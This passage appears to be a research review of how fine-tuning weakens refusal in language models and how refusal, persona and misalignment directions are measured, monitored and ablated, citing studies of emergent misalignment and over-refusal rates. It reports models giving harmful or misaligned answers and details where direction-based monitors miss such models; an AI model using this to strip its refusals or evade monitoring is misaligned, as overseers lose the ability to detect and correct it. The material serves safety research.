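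Asif and Amiri add that fine-tuning distorts the cone by making harmful activations depend more on one of its four directions. The largest coordinate's average share rose from 0.31 to 0.53. However, they report an average entropy of 1.25 for the same distribution, which is inconsistent with an average largest share of 0.53 because that share allows an average entropy of at most 1.21. The evidence for distortion is therefore less secure than the evidence for weaker activation.

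RefusalGuard also preserved refusals during harmless training. When Asif and Amiri fine-tuned the same model on school mathematics, medical questions or general instructions, harmful compliance was 33% to 40% with LoRA and about 4% to 6% with RefusalGuard. RefusalGuard lowered accuracy on the new tasks by about two percentage points. Because LoRA changes weights while RefusalGuard edits activations, this comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, but varying λ does. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 reduced harmful compliance from 41% to 12% and the utility score from 0.781 to 0.772. At 0.5, harmful compliance fell to 7% and utility to 0.749.

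### A refusal signal that later layers override

Guo and colleagues favour the explanation that later layers override a surviving signal. They started from models with extra training on about 10,000 refusals, which answered none of the harmful test requests. After 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama version's harmful compliance was 60%. To trace the change through the network, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to activations from earlier layers. At each layer they computed

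margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

In the aligned model, the margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and further, so the margin stayed negative. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves information about refusal in place. But word scores don't measure the refusal direction directly, and since they matter only relative to one another, the rise in refusal scores could partly reflect a general growth in scores with depth.

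They then copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at the position that predicts the first word of the reply. For each layer, they calculated how much of the aligned margin returned:

effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (aligned margin − fine-tuned margin)

If the margin were −4 in the fine-tuned model, 6 in the aligned model and 1 after patching, the effect would be 50%, because patching would close half the gap between the two models. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the aligned margin. The reverse swap made the aligned model's margin negative.

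The 96.9% figure is less informative than it looks because only normalisation and the output matrix follow the final layer. If these were identical in the two models, copying the entire activation would restore exactly 100% of the margin, whatever had caused the loss of refusals. The smaller effects at earlier layers are more useful because they suggest that a healthy activation in the middle of the network isn't enough to restore refusal. However, these effects may also be smaller because the patch changes only one position, so later attention layers can still bring in altered information from the other tokens.

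The researchers also measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small weight changes. They took the gradient g of the log-probability of each target refusal with respect to a group of weights, averaged the matrices ggᵀ, and used the largest eigenvalue of the average as a measure of sharpness. In the last layer's MLP output weights, fine-tuning increased sharpness 11.2-fold for refusals but only about 1.2-fold for science answers. The increase for refusals may be a result of the model losing refusals rather than the cause, because the gradient of a log-probability is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the target and usually grows when the target becomes less likely.

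Refusals were easy to recover. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to reduce harmful compliance to zero, and after 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase reduced harmful compliance from 60% to 2% without further training. Both results are consistent with a surviving signal, but the phrase could work without one. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that "I'm sorry" can lead a base model to refuse harmless requests too. Using the same ten examples to train a model that had never learned to refuse would show how much of the rapid recovery depends on earlier safety training.

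### Refusal examples and output matching

The experiments with ProCon and RefusalGuard link a stable geometry to safer behaviour. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) show that this link does not always hold. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct with LoRA on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples.

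Without protection, harmful compliance ended above its starting value in all six possible task orders. The average rose from 52% to 69% in Mistral and from 6% to 34% in Llama. The increase depended heavily on task order. Llama's harmful compliance rose to only 10% after science questions when they came first, but averaged 48% when they came last.

To protect the models, the researchers mixed 500 stored examples into each task. Of these, 350 paired harmful requests with refusals, and 150 paired harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful replies. The training loss was

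task loss + β × (loss on the stored replies) + α × (mean squared difference from the original model's token scores)

With β = 1 and α = 0, the model learns to reproduce the stored replies, which are mostly refusals. With β = 0 and α = 1, it learns only to match the original model's outputs on those examples. The researchers tested all four combinations of 0 and 1 for α and β. They measured harmful compliance on 240 HarmBench requests and over-refusal on 500 harmless OR-Bench requests that resemble harmful ones.

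They also estimated a refusal direction at each checkpoint, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 16 in Mistral, from 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts. They then removed the checkpoint's own direction from its activations and counted refusals on 60 other harmful prompts. The table averages three task orders:

| Model and training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Cosine with original | Refusals before ablation | Refusals after ablation |
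|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52% | 13% | 1.000 | 72% | 42% |
| Tasks only | 70% | 4% | 0.737 | 15% | 19% |
| Refusal examples | 1% | 66% | 0.718 | 99% | 80% |
| Output matching | 47% | 18% | 0.976 | 70% | 48% |
| Both | 7% | 61% | 0.960 | 94% | 66% |
| Llama, original | 6% | 72% | 1.000 | 97% | 30% |
| Tasks only | 38% | 11% | 0.891 | 64% | 22% |
| Refusal examples | 1% | 77% | 0.827 | 100% | 94% |
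| Output matching | 5% | 75% | 0.995 | 98% | 28% |
| Both | 1% | 72% | 0.992 | 95% | 44% |

The refusal rates after ablation are approximate, because they come from multiplying average rates by the average share of refusals that survived.

Training on refusal examples made both models much less likely to comply with harmful requests, but more likely to refuse harmless ones. The increase in over-refusal looks small for Llama on OR-Bench because the original model already refused most of these harmless requests. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests, Llama's over-refusal rose from 5% to 25%. Output matching kept both harmful compliance and over-refusal close to the original models' levels. Scores on the three training tasks were similar whichever protection the researchers used, so they would not have revealed the differences in refusal.

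### Why similarity to the old direction is a poor proxy

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with refusal examples rotated the direction by almost the same amount, but harmful compliance was 70% after the first and 1% after the second. Output matching preserved the direction almost perfectly and left harmful compliance at 47%. The model also kept its original behaviour, which included frequent compliance with harmful requests. Llama's original behaviour was safer, so preserving it gave a better result.

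In Llama, the size of the gap along the old direction didn't show which model was safer. Multiplying the average length of δₜ by the average cosine gives an estimate of this gap. It was about 78% of its original size after training on the tasks alone and 75% after training with refusal examples, but the model trained with refusal examples was far safer.

After Llama was trained on refusal examples, its new refusal direction still separated the prompts used to estimate it, but removing that direction eliminated only 6% of refusals. In the version with output matching, removing the direction eliminated 71%. The difference persisted across three random seeds in one task order. In a test of Gemma 2 9B using a single task order, the figures were 15% without output matching and 59% with it.

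Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that the Llama result doesn't prove that refusal has become multidimensional. They fixed the layer before comparing the methods, so a single direction from another layer might still control refusal. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so the estimated direction may partly reflect differences in wording. These limitations matter for explaining how the model refuses, but they don't make the old direction's cosine a good measure of safety.

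The correspondence is also poor for other training methods. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares 20 fine-tuned checkpoints with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Cosines between the directions before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.71 to 0.98 for Qwen3 1.7B. These cosines were only weakly associated with average deterioration across four evaluations, and some checkpoints with cosines near 1 still deteriorated substantially.

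### The post-training method changes the comparison

A change in direction can also reflect how a model learned to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B by three methods: supervised fine-tuning on replies, the same fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether a request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that combines imitation of preferred replies with a penalty on rejected ones.

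In every model, supervised fine-tuning, ORPO and reasoning-based training all moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. The supervised and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-based training. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine between the supervised and ORPO directions fell only from 0.80 to 0.72.

The models' safety differed much more. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests and jailbreaks, harmful compliance was 31% for the supervised version of Gemma, 8% for the reasoning-trained version and 0% for the ORPO version. The reasoning-trained version was thus closer to ORPO in safety, despite its less similar direction. It also refused 1% of harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 36% for the supervised version and 32% for ORPO. Similarity between directions therefore did not predict which models behaved alike.

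The methods also distributed the signal differently across layers. At each layer, Nguyen and colleagues divided the length of the difference in means by the average activation length. With supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, this ratio peaked around layers 22 to 30 in Llama and Qwen, then declined. With reasoning-based training, it rose gradually through the network. Researchers who compare models at a single layer could therefore mistake a change in where the signal is strongest for a change in its overall strength.

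The experiment doesn't fully isolate the training objective. ORPO used 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000, and it needed rejected replies as well as preferred ones. The reasoning-trained Gemma model writes out its reasoning before answering, so part of the difference in its refusal direction may reflect preparation for writing that reasoning rather than a different way of deciding to refuse.

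### Using the direction as a monitor

A direction-based monitor can show that fine-tuning has changed a model's response to a fixed set of prompts, often before anyone generates and grades full replies. Du and colleagues found that the direction rotated most sharply early in training, so checks would be especially useful during the first pass through the data. If the training data contain no examples meant to change refusals, a large rotation is a reason to test the checkpoint's behaviour.

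Estimation error can make the refusal direction appear to rotate. If the errors are independent and as large as in the earlier example with 128 prompts per class, two estimates from an unchanged model would have a cosine of only about 0.5. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces this problem.

The choice of layers to monitor also matters. In the reasoning-trained Gemma model, Nguyen and colleagues steered either the five layers with the largest relative difference in means or the five where patching activations had the largest effect on refusal. Steering the first set reduced harmful compliance by 18.8 percentage points, and steering the second reduced it by 5.8. The layers that look most important can therefore depend on the measurement, and a monitor restricted to one layer may miss a relevant change.

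The cosine between the old and new refusal directions does not show whether fine-tuning made a model safer or less safe, or how often the model refuses harmless requests. The activations' component along the old direction is more informative, but later layers may have stopped using it or started using another signal. Ablation can test whether the model still depends on the direction. Deciding whether to release a checkpoint also requires testing it directly on harmful and harmless requests, because a model that was unsafe before fine-tuning may still be unsafe even if the direction is perfectly preserved.

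## Other concept directions and overall rank during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change many traits besides refusal, such as how readily a model flatters the user or gives harmful advice. Researchers estimate directions for these traits much as they do for refusal and track them during training.

### From a description to a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, begin with a description of a trait in words, such as "evil" or "sycophantic". Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how the description becomes a direction:

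1. Write instructions that should make a model show the trait, and others that should suppress it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction. The usual protocol combines 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 replies.
3. Have a second model score each reply from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and keep only replies that score well on both.
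4. Average the activations over the tokens of the remaining replies, and subtract the average without the trait from the average with it.

A persona vector is therefore another difference in means. Because it averages activations over whole replies instead of the template tokens before them, it can also include the replies' tone and subject matter.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced vectors for four traits through the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could steer the finished chat model. Refusal seems to behave differently, since Du, Li and colleagues found that refusal directions from base models had limited effect in trained models. In OLMo-3, preference optimisation made it harder to induce evil and sycophantic replies by steering, and the reinforcement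 learning that followed added little to this resistance.

### Movement along a trait direction

Much of the evidence on how such directions change comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by Nadaf, reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

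To measure movement, one runs the same texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and takes the cosine between the average change in activation, Δ, and the trait's direction.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) measured this cosine in Qwen2.5 32B after training on the insecure code. Their direction was the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers.

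| Training | Misaligned answers | Cosine of Δ with the direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.10 |

The models rank in the same order by movement and by behaviour here, but movement was measured on the same answers that Drake and Eberstadt had used to estimate the direction. On 200 independent answers, the order stayed the same but all the cosines were negative, even for the models that had become misaligned. A monitor that raised an alarm only for positive cosines would have missed those models.

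The direction also distinguished insecure code from a control, since LoRA training on secure code gave cosines near zero. Movement along the refusal direction did not, because training the instruction-tuned model on secure code moved activations further along it than training on insecure code did. Emergent misalignment is therefore not simply a loss of refusal. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) similarly found no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, in models that gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

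Drake and Eberstadt also built a persona vector by Chen and colleagues' procedure, without any data from misaligned models. Adding it to the original instruction-tuned model raised the share of misaligned answers to 11.5%. Removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce misalignment, whereas removing that model's own misalignment direction roughly halved the share of misaligned answers. The persona vector was therefore sufficient but not necessary for misalignment, as Joad and colleagues found for refusal with directions from single refusal categories.

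Movement along a named direction can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that one fine-tuned model moved 2.4 standard deviations towards "impolite" and 1.5 towards "evil", but cautions against taking such labels as psychological assessments. Its sycophancy direction barely distinguished replies that centred on disagreement with the user from replies that contained none, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the vector for a trait changes with the persona a prompt gives the model. A probe estimated from the default assistant may therefore become less accurate when the model stops behaving like that assistant.

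Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how well the component along a misalignment direction predicts small changes in behaviour within a single fine-tuned model. They took eight questions and either added random tokens to the end or paraphrased them. The table gives rank correlations with how misaligned the replies were, for the usual direction and for one fitted to predict misalignment scores on other prompts:

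| Model and training data | Change to the question | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, bad medical advice | Random tokens | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| | Paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| | Paraphrase | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Random tokens | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | Paraphrase | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The difference in means was unreliable, while the fitted direction always gave at least a moderate correlation.

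### Screening training data

Chen and colleagues also use persona vectors to screen data before training. If the answers in a dataset have an unusually large component along a trait's direction, training on them may strengthen that trait.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tried this on two methods of teaching Qwen3.6 27B the same seven false facts. One method led to more misalignment than the other. Eight persona directions classified held-out examples of their own traits perfectly, but on the training texts, only the sycophancy direction separated the two methods on every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The results don't show whether this difference reflected the misalignment or the way the texts were written. This kind of screening also covers only traits that someone has thought of in advance.

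Drake and Eberstadt used the original model to estimate directions from the text of four harmful datasets. These directions had cosines of only −0.05 to 0.14 with the direction for misaligned behaviour, and adding them caused no more misalignment than adding random directions did. The features that stand out in the training text can therefore be quite different from those that change in the model.

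Li and colleagues had more success with a measure that isn't tied to a specific trait. For each test prompt, they computed the distance between its activation in the original model and the average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data produced more misaligned replies, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The −0.73 correlation is probably stronger than it would be for individual prompts, because they averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer. For the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which may by itself leave more room for a harmful answer.

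### Whether misaligned models share a direction

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) argued that models trained on different bad data develop nearly the same misalignment direction. They extracted a difference-in-means direction from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 14B. Adding it to the original model caused misalignment, and removing it reduced misalignment in that fine-tuned version and two others. Li and colleagues report that the cosine similarities between directions from different versions were mostly above 0.8.

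Nadaf found similar agreement among three published versions of the same model, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on encouragement of extreme sports. Their activation shifts had a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size. But all three datasets give advice in the same question-and-answer format, which could partly explain the agreement.

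Li and colleagues tested this by comparing advice with code. They also rewrote some of the advice as code while keeping its content:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
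| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The direction did not transfer in interventions either. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

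Even directions from different kinds of advice may have less in common than their cosines suggest. Drake and Eberstadt found that the cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04 after whitening. The highest whitened cosine among their four datasets was 0.27, between code and medical advice. Whitening can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal. But when they retrained on the insecure code with different random seeds, the directions had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another, so the low values for different datasets are not just noise. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the directions only partly share a subspace.

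Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked instead for shared components. In three versions of Qwen2.5 3B trained on the same kinds of advice, they ranked 368 attention heads (the parallel parts of attention blocks) by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions, compared with about 0.001 expected if the rankings were random.

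They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output:

| Training data | Misaligned before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer, which makes this a fairly strong control, although the test used only nine prompts. The shared heads may not be specific to misalignment. All three directions came from the same pairs of answers, and heads important for giving any kind of advice might also have ranked highly. Replacing the medical heads hardly affected a model trained on good medical advice, but this doesn't show which heads would have ranked highest in that model.

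A single direction may also be too simple to describe misalignment, because misaligned models misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could show very different mixes of these kinds.

### What rank-one adapters show

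Soligo and colleagues took their direction from a model trained with a rank-one adapter. Such a small change is evidently enough to cause broad misalignment, but the resulting change in activations may have more than one dimension, as it may after any low-rank change in weights.

A low rank doesn't reliably produce misalignment either. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on insecure code, rank-one adapters caused the most misalignment in the 32B model, but in the 7B and 14B models the misalignment rate was at most about 2% at every rank. They suggest that a low-rank adapter relies on an existing tendency towards misalignment, while a higher-rank one can learn to write insecure code without that tendency. Their rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better than the rank-one adapters, so the difference at 32B may depend on training progress as well as rank.

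Earlier work had reported that a rank-one adapter turns sharply during training, around the time misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 14B by training it on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. If v is the adapter's vector at step t, they computed

cos(v₍ₜ₋₅₎ − vₜ, v₍ₜ₊₅₎ − vₜ)

This value is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses direction. It rose suddenly around step 200 of the first phase, but not in the later phases. A sharp turn in the adapter therefore does not reliably indicate a change in behaviour.

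They also found that answer length had confounded one of their results. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the model's misalignment and protect it from further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice made the model misaligned again.

### Blocking the direction during training

Interventions during training give conflicting results. Nadaf estimated a low-dimensional persona subspace in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning, then removed that subspace from the activations throughout training on bad advice. None of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the intervention and 27.5% when Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same dimension. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the intervention may have blocked the training task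 along with its side effects.

When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, the misalignment rate fell by about a third. The model evidently needed the subspace to learn misalignment, but once it had learned, it may have expressed misalignment partly through other directions. Removing the same subspace from the weight gradients had no effect (the misalignment rates were 26.6% and 26.7%), so preventing weight updates along a direction has a very different effect from preventing activations along it.

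Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a multiple of the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from 24% to 50% in the 7B model, while random vectors of the same size did not raise it. The increase probably occurs because training compensates for the subtraction by pushing activations the other way, and this push remains when the subtraction stops. Chen and colleagues use the same effect in reverse by adding a harmful trait's vector during training, so that training shifts the model itself less toward that trait.

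### Traces of narrow training in unrelated text

The shift that fine-tuning produces can also reveal what the training data were about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues study it with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text, and record the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.
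2. Subtract one model's activations from the other's and average over the passages, separately for each position.
3. Convert the average difference into words, either with the logit lens or by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it replies to unrelated requests.

The passages are unrelated to the fine-tuning, so any trace of its subject must be something the model now adds to its activations regardless of the text. For a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, the resulting words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model recommended high-growth stocks.

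The experiments covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, and others had learned bad advice, a love of cats or a word-guessing game. Another language model then tried to work out what each one had learned. Given the activation differences and five questions to ask each model, it identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions.

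To test whether this shift affects the models' predictions, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the average difference with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models they tested, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them. As a control, they did the same with differences between pairs of real activations, since random vectors might lie in directions that have little effect on later layers. This had almost no effect. The shift therefore looks like overfitting, in which the model predicts its training topic in every context because every training example was about it.

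Mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace considerably, even with only one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data. When the two were mixed equally, the investigating model could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. But the fine-tuned models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

Minder and colleagues warn that these artificial test models may be unrealistically easy to study. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little readable trace, so a method that works on narrowly trained models may fail on a commercial one. The warning also applies to research on emergent misalignment, which produced six of the 33 models. A direction estimated from one of these models may partly represent its training topic, such as medicine, finance or sport.

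### Overall rank during post-training

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely a model's activations vary, without choosing a concept. The paper runs many texts through each checkpoint, records the last-layer activation at each text's final token and computes RankMe, the version of entropy-based effective rank that uses squared singular values.

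They measured RankMe during the three stages of training that produced Tülu 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 8B. It rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and again during preference optimisation, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. They point out that the preference optimisation loss has the same form as contrastive losses in computer vision, which train a network to tell matching examples from non-matching ones and also tend to raise the rank.

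They link the later fall to less varied output. Their evidence is pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model scored higher after reinforcement learning than before when given 16 attempts, but lower when given 256.

For example, suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem in 2% of its attempts. The first scores 50% however many attempts it gets. The second scores about 28% with 16 attempts and 99% with 256. Reinforcement learning may make a model more like the first by making it more reliable on some problems but less likely to find unusual solutions to others.

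RankMe is only indirectly connected to pass@k, because RankMe measures how activations differ between texts, whereas pass@k depends on how replies to the same problem differ. The Tülu stages also came in a fixed order and used different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

RankMe also doesn't show which concept changed. Suppose activations vary along three orthogonal directions, with a variance of 8 for topic, 1 for refusal and 1 for flattery. RankMe is then 1.89. If training doubles the variance along either the refusal or the flattery direction, RankMe rises to 2.14.

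A concept can also matter a lot while contributing little to the total variance. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in OLMo 2 7B, the model's accuracy on science questions fell from 97% to 16%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy stayed at 97%.

RankMe doesn't change if fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, because the differences between activations stay the same. It therefore wouldn't show the constant shifts that Minder and colleagues could read as "stocks" or "investments", or a uniform shift towards refusal.
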